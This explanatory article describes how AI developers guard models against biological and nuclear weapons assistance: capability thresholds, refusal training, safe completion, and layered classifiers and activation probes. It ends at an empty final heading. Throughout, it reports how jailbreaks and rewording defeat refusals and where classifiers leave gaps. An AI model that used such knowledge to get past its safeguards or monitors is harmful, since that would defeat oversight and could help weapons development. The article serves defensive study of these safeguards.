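# AI safeguards against biological and nuclear weapons assistance: how they work and how well they resist jailbreaks

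## What these safeguards are meant to stop

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from vast amounts of text, including textbooks, scientific papers and online discussions among working biologists. A model that can explain to a student how a vaccine works may also be able to help make a biological weapon. Developers of the most capable models try to prevent such harmful help with safeguards, or guard-rails, built into the model or placed around it. They train the model to decline certain requests, run separate AI systems that screen questions and answers, watch accounts for signs of misuse, limit some abilities to users they have vetted, and sometimes remove dangerous material from the training data.

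The strongest public models come from Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it; and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that every safety framework published by a leading developer by July 2025 mentioned biological risk. Anthropic considers the danger low-probability but high-impact, and its own staff disagree about how large it is. Google DeepMind describes the harm estimates in its *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* as highly uncertain because there is so little historical data. Some weapons specialists are more skeptical. *Possible Is Not Plausible* (Arnold and Mauroni, 2026) calls current talk about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons fantastical.

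Developers therefore base their safeguards on a description of an attacker and the help that attacker would need, because they cannot tune the safeguards to a known rate of attacks.

### The novice and the expert team

These plans address two kinds of attacker. One is a novice, either a person or a small group, with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, who wants to recreate an existing weapon. The other is an expert team with money and laboratories that wants to develop a new one.

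Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of a single model from September of that year, gives exact definitions of both threats. A model has "CB-1" capabilities (CB for chemical and biological) if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain a weapon and use it, with the potential for catastrophic damage. It has "CB-2" capabilities if it can replace the scarce experts whose absence now holds back work on new weapons, so that a well-resourced team could get from design to deployment without recruiting one of the world's few leading specialists. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* draws much the same distinction, between people with minimal expertise who recreate a biological threat and highly skilled actors who create weapons.

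Novices and expert teams need different kinds of help. A novice mostly needs published knowledge put in order, including which of several contradictory sources to trust and what to do when a step fails. An expert team already has that knowledge. It needs rare judgement and original ideas, and its questions look much like those of a pharmaceutical laboratory. Blocking recipes for known agents therefore does little against an expert team, and blocking advanced molecular biology hinders many honest researchers to stop very few attackers.

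### Knowledge and material

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, meaning highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Producing it takes large industrial plants, which so far only states have built, and governments guard and count the existing stocks. Governments also keep much of the design knowledge secret, so a chatbot trained on public text has comparatively little of it to pass on, and a person who extracted all of that would still need the fissile material.

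Biological weapons face fewer such obstacles. The research literature is open because medicine depends on it, and many pathogens occur in nature. Anthropic argued that cheaper DNA synthesis, standardised reagent kits and easy access to ordinary laboratory equipment have weakened material barriers that used to act as a passive defence. As those barriers fall, a novice is held back more by a lack of knowledge and laboratory skill, and a model may be able to supply some of both. Unlike a web page, a capable model can help when an unfamiliar procedure goes wrong. The possible damage also differs, because a contagious virus can spread far beyond the place of the attack.

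Experts disagree about how much of a barrier laboratory skill is. Part of that skill is tacit knowledge, such as how a reaction should look at the right moment, or habits that written protocols don't record. If people can learn this only through long practice, a chatbot's advice would help a novice little. In 2024 Anthropic ran a pilot in which eight people carried out basic laboratory procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. The company saw no sign that Claude helped, but everyone did surprisingly well. This hints that a lack of tacit knowledge may stop fewer people than many experts have supposed, though the pilot was too small and its tasks too simple to settle the question. OpenAI still considers physical access to laboratories and sensitive materials a barrier, though not an absolute one.

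### When stronger safeguards become mandatory

Each company has set capability thresholds that determine which models need stronger safeguards. Once a model reaches a threshold, or the company can no longer show that the model falls below it, those safeguards must be in place before release.

In May 2025, Anthropic activated a package of measures named AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) for Claude Opus 4 because, after testing, it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic described the decision as a precaution, not a finding that the model had crossed that threshold.

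The threshold has since changed. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that contains the thresholds, between September 2023 and May 2026. The company completely rewrote the policy in February 2026, and version 3.3, effective from 26 May, revised the threshold for new weapons. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, compares the two wordings. The older one concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, while the newer one requires that the model be able to substitute for world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but read literally, it looks like a higher threshold. A model that considerably sped up such a team without replacing the specialist it lacked could have met the old description but would not meet the new one.

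The scope has also narrowed. The threshold in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (February 2025) covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. CB-1 and CB-2 leave out radiological and nuclear weapons, although Anthropic also has a classifier for nuclear questions.

Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as a CB-1 model but not a CB-2 one, with stronger evidence for the first judgement. On a set of virology questions with images, the model scored 0.58, compared with an average of 0.221 for human experts, and on two long planning tasks it passed the 0.80 mark that Anthropic had set as notable. For the CB-2 judgement, the company relied heavily on experts who worked with the model. They found few original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only a specialist would catch, and none rated it equal to a world-leading expert. But the panels were small and their members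 did not always agree. Two chemistry experts rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while a third gave it zero. Anthropic holds the CB-2 judgement "with some uncertainty" and still restricted the model's help with advanced research biology.

OpenAI's counterpart to CB-1 is a level named "High". The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the definition, under which a model is High in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy such a model until its safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. The next level up is "Critical", which in biology includes enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent. At that level OpenAI also requires safeguards during development,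 whether or not it plans a release. The first system OpenAI treated as High in biology, in July 2025, was ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a user's behalf.

OpenAI is also changing its rules. In May 2026 it published a companion document (OpenAI, 2026) that ties its practices to Californian and European law and leaves the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that by August the company was rewriting the framework itself, after a model named Astra had come close to the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. On 1 September OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the cybersecurity threshold, making it the first model the company had designated Critical. OpenAI still uses both the High and Critical levels for biology, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card*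 (2026), of 17 November, has separate evaluations for each.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, version 3.1 (17 April 2026), instead uses a single "critical capability level" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. A model reaches it by giving attackers with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm on a severe scale. Version 3.1 also added a lower "tracked" level for attacks that would do significant but not severe harm. Both levels depend on the attacker's resources and the size of the damage, not on whether the weapon is new. On a plain reading, help for a well-funded expert team falls outside both levels.

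A Gemini model at either level needs safeguards and an assessment of the remaining risk before public release. At the critical level, Google DeepMind also requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough to deploy. The company publishes its findings on particular models separately. One commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the new level but objected that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with little outside accountability. Much of that objection also applies to Anthropic and OpenAI, since each decides whether its own models have reached a threshold.

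All of these thresholds depend on uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than with other available resources. The companies define those resources differently. OpenAI uses the tools of 2021, Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI, and Anthropic's threshold of early 2025 used search engines and textbooks. None of these baselines includes a rival's chatbot, so a model can cross a threshold even if a competitor already offers the same help. However, when Google DeepMind later decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider whether other public models are as capable and less well protected. Weak safeguards at another company can therefore give it a reason to accept weaker safeguards on its own models.

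### Where the line runs

In a simple example published by Anthropic, a recipe for mustard is allowed but a recipe for mustard gas is not. The example illustrates a constitution, here meaning the written rules on what content to allow and block. A developer uses these rules to generate training data for a classifier, a separate AI system, usually smaller than the model it protects, that flags harmful questions or answers.

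Few real requests are as clear-cut as one about mustard gas. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the limits the company set for Claude Fable 5 that August. People can ask the model to interpret laboratory results, explain symptoms or teach them biology, and clinicians get more support than before. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design go to Claude Opus 5, a model with weaker biological abilities. Passing a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it is called fallback.

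Virology and toxicology are on the list because much of the work in them is dual-use research, which serves medicine or science but could also help someone make a weapon. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people from. The blood-pressure drug captopril exists because scientists isolated the components of a snake venom that make blood pressure collapse. A request for help with either kind of work can look the same whether it comes from a drug company or from someone posing as one, and Anthropic expects sophisticated attackers to exploit this.

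Wherever developers draw the line between harmful and harmless requests, a safeguard will make two kinds of error. A false positive blocks a harmless request, and a false negative lets a harmful one through. Developers can reduce one kind by accepting more of the other. Anthropic released Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked, knowing this would frustrate legitimate users, because it judged that a single false negative might be catastrophic. The August update moved the line, but the classifier still blocks some requests that are very probably harmless, as a safety margin.

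### Jailbreaks, and the layers they have to pass

Some false negatives are simple oversights, while others occur because a user deliberately looked for them. A jailbreak is an input built to make a model give help that its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak is one method that works across most harmful questions in a field. It is the greater worry because making a weapon involves many steps, so an attacker would need many answers. There is no common standard for "universal". In one programme of authorised attacks, Anthropic counted a jailbreak as universal only if it drew detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. A later public contest had eight questions. One entry got through all eight but was still considered borderline, partly because the entrant had to rework it substantially for some of the questions.

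Because any single safeguard can fail, developers stack them. Anthropic's October 2024 plan is typical. Access controls come first and determine which safeguards apply to a user, with looser settings for those whose identity and purpose the company has checked. A classifier then checks the question. If it doesn't flag the question, the request reaches the model, which may refuse because of its training. If the model does answer, a classifier scores the text as it appears and can cut it off partway. Slower and more thorough systems later check conversations, pass suspicious ones to human reviewers and look for new jailbreaks, which engineers then try to block. The newest Claude models, from November 2026, use access controls in this way. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong biology safeguards, while Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites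 biomedical organisations to apply for Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model.

A drawback of stacking safeguards is that a working layer can hide a broken one. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026, both with all its safeguards on and with some switched off. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), every version with full safeguards refused a set of requests for help in evading biosecurity screening. With the surrounding classifiers off, an early version of the model rarely refused them, although previous models in the series had refused on their own. OpenAI then supplied an updated version, which refused every request without the classifiers.

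## How models are trained to refuse

A language model first learns to predict text, in a stage called pretraining, which is the longest part of its training. A model with only this training has no tendency to refuse, and will continue a dangerous passage as readily as a harmless one. Developers then train it to follow instructions, and use refusal training to teach it to decline some of them. Refusal training changes how the model responds but isn't designed to erase the knowledge gained in pretraining, so anyone who gets past the refusal can still obtain that knowledge.

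### From a written policy to a refusal

Developers first write a policy that sets out what the model may and may not provide for each category of harm. They collect example requests, some plainly harmful, some harmless and some in between. The model first trains on sample answers that follow the policy, a step called supervised fine-tuning, which teaches it roughly how to behave. It then writes its own answers, and a grader scores them against the policy. In the last step, reinforcement learning, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. After many rounds, the model also declines harmful requests it has never seen, provided they resemble the ones in its training.

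At first the graders were people. *Constitutional AI* (2022) described a way to replace human judgements of harm with those of an AI that works from a short list of written principles, called a constitution. This constitution guides the training of the model itself, unlike a classifier's constitution.

Refusal rates vary widely between models. In May 2026, *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 15 plainly harmful biology requests, five times each. Eight models refused at least 95% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused once in 75 attempts.

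### Consulting the policy before answering

With either kind of grader, the model is never given the policy and has to infer the rules from scored examples. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) gives this as one reason models refuse some harmless requests and answer some harmful ones. Another reason it gives is that models had to answer immediately, without time to reason through borderline cases.

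OpenAI's remedy applies to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The company first trains such a model to be helpful, without any safety data. It then adds the relevant part of its policy to each example request and has the model reason through and answer it. A grading model that is also given the policy filters out poor examples. OpenAI removes the policy text from the remaining examples and trains the model on them, so that it learns to apply the rules from memory. OpenAI then uses reinforcement learning, again with a grader that is given the policy.

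In December 2024, OpenAI reported that o1, a model trained this way, resisted jailbreaks better than the older GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless requests. In one example, o1 deciphered a disguised request, identified it as an attempt to get around the policy, and refused. Other researchers have adapted the method. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) uses examples from a stronger reasoning model to train a weaker one.

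### Judging the answer instead of the question

Until 2025, OpenAI's models mostly either answered a request in full or refused it outright, depending on what the user seemed to want. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows that this approach was fragile. OpenAI's o3 model refused a suspiciously worded question about pyrotechnics but fully answered a neutral version that asked for the same information.

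This weakness was especially awkward in biology because most high-risk questions are dual-use, so their wording reveals little about the user's purpose. Much of the danger depends on how detailed the answer is. A general explanation may be fine for a student even when a working procedure on the same topic would help an attacker. Because the model could only answer or refuse, policy writers had to choose between turning away many legitimate researchers and letting dangerous detail through.

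OpenAI introduced safe completion with GPT-5 in August 2025. Under this approach, the model can answer in full, give a general answer that leaves out operational detail, or refuse with a reason and safer alternatives. The choice depends on whether the answer would make it materially easier to cause harm. The model should also refuse a user who states a plan to hurt people, even if it would otherwise answer the question in general terms.

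During reinforcement learning, graders score each answer for helpfulness and for safety, both from 0 to 1, and multiply the two:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Suppose a detailed answer to a dangerous question scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety. The two scores are multiplied, so its reward is 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A general answer that scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety earns 0.6, so training pushes the model towards that kind of answer. Useful alternatives also count as help, so a refusal that offers them earns more than a bare refusal.

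To test the method on biology, OpenAI used 620 prompts, including some that only looked dangerous, to compare two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. The safe-completion version gave unsafe answers at about the same rate as the refusal version, but those answers were less harmful, and it scored roughly half a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, was also much safer than o3. Graders rated 14.7% of its unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, against 42.7% of o3's. But GPT-5 and o3 differ in many ways besides safety training, so the first comparison is better evidence of what safe completion does.

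Research elsewhere has moved in a similar direction. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for instance, keeps the model's decision to refuse but steers the wording towards explanation and constructive alternatives.

### Why trained refusals fail

An influential explanation dates from 2023, when Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, traced jailbreaks to two features of how developers train models.

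One reason refusal training can fail is that the same model is trained to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and these goals can conflict. An attacker can write a request in which refusing would go against the first two goals, and the model sometimes complies.

The other is that safety training covers far fewer languages, formats and subjects than pretraining does. A model may therefore be able to answer a request that looks nothing like those it was trained to refuse.

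Wei and colleagues built attacks on both principles and tested them on leading models of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. The attacks drew relevant answers to more than 96% of the harmful requests, including all 32 that the researchers had adapted from the developers' own red-teaming. The researchers did not grade the answers for accuracy. Those models are long out of date, and OpenAI reported that reasoning over a policy generalizes well to unfamiliar kinds of request. Still, the researchers gave reasons to doubt that larger models would solve the problem. Making a model larger does not remove the conflict between its training goals, and safety training has to cover every new ability the model gains.

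Models can also fail to refuse requests on particular subjects, even without a jailbreak. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) put 398 high-risk biology requests directly to 52 models between April and July 2026. The four models that refused most often still answered some requests, and 42–45% of those were on a single theme, which the researchers keep secret. Most of the 52 models answered every request on that theme.

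More recent results on the same test are no more reassuring. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) compared 13 models. The best refused 77.1% of the requests, and ten refused 35.9% or fewer. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, scored 61.3% in this report but 47.1% in the earlier study. If both teams ran the same published model, the gap must come from how they ran or graded it, so modest differences between models on this test mean little.

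### How much depends on wording

*A Blind Spot in Alignment* (Quan, Hao and colleagues, August 2026) measured how well models' refusals of biological requests hold up when the wording changes. Its test set, SPIKE-Bench, has 631 requests to design a protein toxin, based on known toxins in a public database that come from bacteria and from animals such as snakes and scorpions. The researchers gave each request once to each of 32 models. They used public interfaces to test the closed models, several of them in March 2026.

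Twenty models refused fewer than 5% of the requests. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini refused more than 90%. The later GPT-5.2 refused 42.3%. Reasoning did not always help. GPT-OSS-120B refused 2.7%, and in one published case it answered after reasoning incorrectly that the policy did not forbid the request.

The researchers used software to check whether each protein was biologically plausible and probably toxic, since a model can answer a request without producing anything dangerous. Across the 32 models, the share of requests that led to a protein passing every check ranged from 0% to 50.7%, with a median of 11.4%, and had almost no correlation with the refusal rate. DeepSeek-V3 refused no requests and GPT-5.2 refused 42.3%, yet both produced such proteins for about 24% of requests. Some models that rarely refuse look safe only because their proteins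 are nonsense, and they could become more dangerous as they get better at biology.

These figures are predictions, since nobody made the proteins. Toxins don't spread from person to person as viruses can, and some in the test set have medical uses, so a low refusal rate may partly reflect a developer's choice about what to allow.

The researchers had an AI reword 50 of the requests in four ways. GPT-5 had produced a protein that passed the checks for 2% of the original wordings, but it did so for between 40% and 52% of the reworded requests, depending on the method. GPT-5 Mini's rate rose from 0% to between 24% and 58%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed at 0%. GPT-5 had refused 97.5% of the full set of requests, but because a refused request yields no protein, it can have refused at most 60% of the reworded ones under any of the four methods. Fifty requests is a small sample,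 but even the low end of the margin of error for GPT-5's 52% result is 38.5%.

It would be a mistake to credit training alone for Claude's result. A closed model's public interface may include a separate filter, and this study did not distinguish the filter's blocks from the model's own refusals. Other work suggests that the difference matters:

- In the test by Weidener and colleagues, every Anthropic refusal of the 15 harmful requests came back as a filter block.
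- Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026), in *BioSecBench-Refusal*, found in July that the filter around GPT-5.5 blocked 40% of routine research tasks, while the model itself declined 4%.
- When Marshall and colleagues retested Gemini 3.1 Pro in July, its refusal rate had risen from 45.5% to 73.5% within weeks. Filter blocks had gone from none of its refusals to almost all of them.

### A specialised classifier against general filters

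Quan and colleagues also built their own classifier, BioSafe-Guard. They took a small language model already trained on biomedical papers and trained it further on 300 toxin requests and 300 harmless ones. They compared BioSafe-Guard with general-purpose filters, which screen for many kinds of harm.

| Filter | Original toxin requests caught | Reworded requests caught, by method | Harmless requests blocked |
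|---|---|---|---|
| BioSafe-Guard | 98.9% | 80–96% | 1.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 84.5% | 0–52% | 11.3% |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 50.9% | 0% | 9.3% |

BioSafe-Guard did far better even though the other two are more than 20 times its size. However, the test suited it, because its training requests came from the same database as the test requests, though not from the same proteins. The researchers also excluded any mention of toxins or pathogens from the harmless test requests, so the 1% false-positive rate is weak evidence of how often the classifier would block a toxicologist's legitimate requests.

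Most of BioSafe-Guard's advantage on requests in their original wording came from training on relevant examples. A general language model trained on the same 600 examples caught 97.8% of these requests. BioSafe-Guard's biomedical background mattered more when the requests were reworded. Under the rewording method that reduced detection most, the general model caught 54% and BioSafe-Guard caught 80%. All seven of the original requests that BioSafe-Guard missed concerned proteins with accepted uses in medicine, agriculture or research. More training may not fix such dual-use cases.

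### Why developers added separate systems

Refusal training alone can stop most direct, undisguised requests if the developer has trained the model thoroughly in the relevant field. Unlike a simple block, it also lets the model give a student a useful explanation while leaving out the operational detail.

Refusal training is much less dependable against people who try to defeat it. In tests that Anthropic published in early 2025, 86% of jailbreak attempts succeeded against a Claude model without classifiers. Trained refusals can also weaken from one model version to the next, as they did in the early version of GPT-6.2 Astra that SecureBio tested.

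A separate classifier avoids the conflict between goals because it only has to detect harmful content, not be helpful. Developers can retrain it against a new jailbreak without altering the main model. If it checks answers as well as questions, it can catch harmful answers to innocent-looking requests. Account monitoring can also connect questions that a user has spread over many conversations.

A classifier can still have gaps in coverage, as ShieldGemma's results show. Wei and colleagues argued that a safeguard has to be as sophisticated as the model it protects, since attackers will otherwise exploit abilities that the safeguard lacks. This standard is difficult for classifiers to meet because they are usually much smaller than the models they guard.

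## How classifiers screen questions and answers

The fullest public account of a weapons classifier comes from Anthropic, which described its Constitutional Classifiers in February 2025 and published a stronger and much cheaper design in January 2026. In both versions, engineers train a general language model further so that it only flags forbidden content. This specialised model costs less to run than an ordinary model given written instructions to check every conversation, and engineers can repair a weakness by adding examples of it to the training data.

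### From written rules to training examples

The constitution has a list of restricted content and a list of permitted content. For chemical weapons, the restricted list includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted list includes common medicines, the properties of household chemicals and school chemistry. Anthropic calls the permitted list essential for keeping false positives down. Without harmless examples that are similar to restricted content, a classifier can easily end up flagging the whole subject.

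Anthropic then uses a language model to write training examples. This "helpful-only" model, trained to follow instructions but not to refuse, writes questions for every category, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals it still produces. Software creates variations of the remaining examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the classifier learns to recognise the same content in different wordings. Anthropic also adds attacks that a model generates from descriptions of older ones, and harmless questions that come from contractors, not from customers' conversations.

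All the training examples are generated from the written rules, so to change the policy, engineers edit the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifier. They don't have to wait for real attacks to collect examples. But the invented questions may not resemble the ones people ask, and Anthropic suggested in 2026 that data closer to real traffic might produce better classifiers.

### Stopping an answer partway

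The first version used an input classifier to check the question and an output classifier to check the answer. Checking answers is harder because chatbots display them while still writing them. Users would have to wait if the system held back the text until it had checked the whole answer, but they could already have read harmful text if the system checked the answer only after displaying it.

The output classifier produces a new score after every token (a word or part of a word). The score, between 0 and 1, estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, given the part already written. As soon as the score passes a set threshold, the system stops the answer.

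Each example answer in the training data has a single label, harmful or harmless, for the whole text. Training pushes the score at every token towards that label. In real use, however, one high score settles the matter, because the system can't restart an answer when later scores turn out lower. Anthropic built this into the training by gradually changing which score counts:

training score = (1 − ω) × current score + ω × highest score so far

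The weight ω starts at 0 and reaches 1 three-quarters of the way through training. At first each token's own score counts, which keeps training stable. By the end only the highest score so far counts, so a single false alarm in a harmless answer adds to the penalty at every token that follows.

When a classifier stops an answer, the user sees the text break off. Kaj Sotala described a case in a comment on Stein-Perlman's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025). Sotala had asked Claude Opus how a fictional galactic empire might control its frontier planets. The answer ended mid-sentence and the chat closed. Sotala guessed that the setting's genetically engineered characters had triggered a bioengineering filter.

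The system also has to stop a flagged answer immediately. In Anthropic's first programme of authorised attacks, staff traced an apparent universal jailbreak to an error in the software around the classifier. The classifier worked, but the error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after it had flagged an answer.

### The first version's test and its costs

Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. It sent them to the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with and without classifiers built from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. The classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

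All the prompts came from ten questions about chemical weapons, so the test did not cover biological or nuclear weapons. Another model graded the answers by comparing them with those of a model without safeguards. An attempt counted as successful if its answer covered at least a quarter of the topics in the unprotected model's answer, including at least two harmful ones. This threshold is easy to meet, which makes the 4.4% success rate more impressive. Anthropic also included 5,681 attempts that used methods absent from the classifiers' training data, and no single method of disguise drew answers to all ten questions.

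Other features of the test favoured the classifiers. Anthropic chose their thresholds partly by how many jailbreak attempts from its own collection they caught. The test prompts were also machine-written, without the adjustments a determined person would make. In a public contest that same month, one team found a universal jailbreak.

An earlier prototype gives some idea of what each classifier contributes. When Anthropic replayed a sample of prompts from human attackers, 14% succeeded against Claude's trained refusals alone. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding the output classifier cut it to 0.5%, so most of the gain came from screening the questions. But the prototype was so strict that it also refused about 44% of ordinary requests, too many for a commercial product.

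The improved version, which screened only for chemical weapons, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations. That is about 19 extra refusals, too few for Anthropic to rule out chance. The false-positive rate on ordinary traffic was about 1.74% when Anthropic used the same method with the prototype's broader constitution, which covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Refusals rose more noticeably among questions about chemistry, so chemists would see a larger increase than the average.

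Running the classifiers added 23.7% to the model's computing cost. Anthropic estimated this figure from the cost per token on a sample of real traffic, assuming an efficient set-up. Smaller classifiers would have been cheaper, but in Anthropic's experiments larger ones caught more attacks at the same false-positive rate.

### Judging the question and the answer together

Anthropic's testers found that separate classifiers for questions and answers can miss attacks in which the question and the answer could each pass as harmless and the subject is clear only when the two are read together. The January 2026 design, which Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes for general readers, fixes much of this weakness with an "exchange classifier". This classifier scores the question first, then scores the answer in small batches together with the question as the model writes.

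Anthropic's existing input classifier worked well when given both the question and the answer, so the company didn't have to train a new kind of classifier. Human attackers' serious successes per attempt fell by more than half. But the input classifier was a larger model than the output classifier it replaced, so using it to monitor every answer raised the cost of running the classifiers by 50%.

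To reduce the compute needed for screening, Anthropic put a lighter classifier in front of the exchange classifier. The lighter one screens everything and passes only the exchanges it flags to the heavier one. Because a flag at the first stage leads to a closer check rather than a refusal, engineers can set that stage to flag far more than they would want to block. In the first version, the lighter classifier was about a third of the size of the heavier one and passed on roughly 10% of traffic. The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. Much of this saving came from an updated, more efficient heavy classifier, which would have cut compute threefold even without a lighter one in front of it.

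### Reading the model's internal activity

The next step was to replace the lighter classifier with something that costs almost nothing. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers, known as activations, from which the next layers work out what to write. The model computes them anyway and normally discards them. A linear probe takes these numbers and combines them into a single score:

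score = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations at one token, w is a list of weights the probe learns in training, and b is a constant. The dot means the probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The function σ turns the total into a number between 0 and 1.

Anthropic uses Google's open-weight Gemma 3 models to illustrate how much computation a probe saves. A probe on the 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running the 4-billion-parameter model as a separate classifier would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

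Such a simple formula is prone to false alarms, and two changes to the training made it usable. Anthropic averages the score over 16 tokens, so that one odd word can't trigger a flag. It also gives each token a weight that grows exponentially with the token's score before σ is applied. Without this weighting, if two exchanges began with the same harmless sentences and only one later turned harmful, training would push the probe towards a score of 0.5 throughout the shared opening, because that opening would carry the harmful label half the time. Because of the weighting, tokens that look harmless count for very little, so the probe is barely penalized for scoring the opening as harmless, while a confident alarm in an exchange that stays harmless is penalized heavily.

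Anthropic tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers whose work was not used in training. The best version, which used every layer of the model, missed about 1.4% of attacks. It did better than the lighter classifier and almost as well as one built from Claude Haiku 4.5. But it also flagged more harmless scientific requests, which is a good reason to require a second check before blocking anything a probe flags.

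The probe and the separate classifier tend to make different mistakes, so averaging their scores worked better than either alone. Anthropic also argues that attackers will find a model's activations harder to manipulate than its visible text. That is plausible, but Anthropic's human testers attacked the combined system, so their results don't show how much of the system's strength comes from the probe.

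In the final design, a probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 screens every exchange. If its score passes a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 also examines the exchange, and the system bases its decision on a weighted average of the two raw scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe. For a month from 1 December 2025, Anthropic ran the system as a shadow deployment, scoring live traffic without acting on the results. The probe sent about 5.5% of queries to the second stage, and the complete system flagged 0.05%, which would have been refused if the system had been active.

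The paper compares four designs, with the cost of the older pair of classifiers set at 100:

| Design | Computing cost | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Light classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and exchange classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% |

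The last design costs roughly 40 times less than the single exchange classifier. Anthropic estimates that it would add about 1% to the cost of serving Claude Opus 4.

The improvement in refusals is less clear. Anthropic reports a drop of 87%, but this compares the 0.05% with the 0.38 points of the 2025 test, which used a different model and a narrower constitution. When Anthropic rebuilt the older design for the 2026 paper, that design refused only 0.073% of live traffic, so by that comparison the drop is about a third. The probe design also refused slightly more than the two designs before it. Anthropic had tuned the classifiers in those two designs to refuse about 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations, so their low rates on live traffic partly reflect that target. A flag rate also doesn't show how many flagged users were harmless, which depends mostly on how rare real attackers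 are.

By the summer of 2026, Anthropic was using the same arrangement against cyberattacks. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that a probe checks every request to Claude Opus 5 and passes suspicious ones to a second model. The check covers everything Claude takes in, including files, search results and material from connected tools, so a user can trigger it without typing anything suspicious.

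### Why two stages cost less

The saving follows from a short formula. If c1 is the cost of the first stage, c2 the cost of the second, and p the share of traffic that the first stage escalates, then

cost = c1 + p × c2

Take some illustrative numbers, which are not Anthropic's. The first stage costs 1% as much as running the main model, the second costs 50%, and 5% of traffic goes on to it. The total is 1% + 0.05 × 50% = 3.5% of the main model's cost. Sending everything to the second stage would cost 50%, about 14 times as much. (The 3.5 in the table is a different quantity, a percentage of what the older classifiers cost.)

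How much computation this saves depends heavily on who is using the model. If 20% of traffic looked suspicious enough to escalate, as it might on a service for biologists, the same system would use 11% as much computation as the main model.

The formula also shows why the probe reduced costs so much. With a light classifier, the first stage cost about a third as much as the second and escalated 10% of traffic. If the second stage's cost is 1, the total is 0.33 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.43. The first stage accounts for about 77% of that, the share Anthropic reports. Escalating fewer exchanges would have saved little, because most of the money went on screening harmless ones. A probe brings the first stage's cost, c1, close to zero. With 5.5% of traffic escalated, the system then costs about 18 times less than running the second stage on everything, before counting any gain from a more efficient second-stage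 model.

What a two-stage system gains in cost it can lose in coverage. The usual measure of coverage is recall, the share of harmful exchanges that a system catches, and the recall of two stages in a row is the product of their separate rates:

overall recall = r1 × r2

In another illustrative case, if the first stage escalates 95% of harmful exchanges and the second catches 90% of those, the system catches 85.5%. Improving the second stage cannot raise the total above 95%, because that stage never receives the exchanges that the first stage missed. Developers can raise r1 by making the first stage escalate more readily, but this also raises p and the cost.

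### OpenAI's monitor, and what other developers disclose

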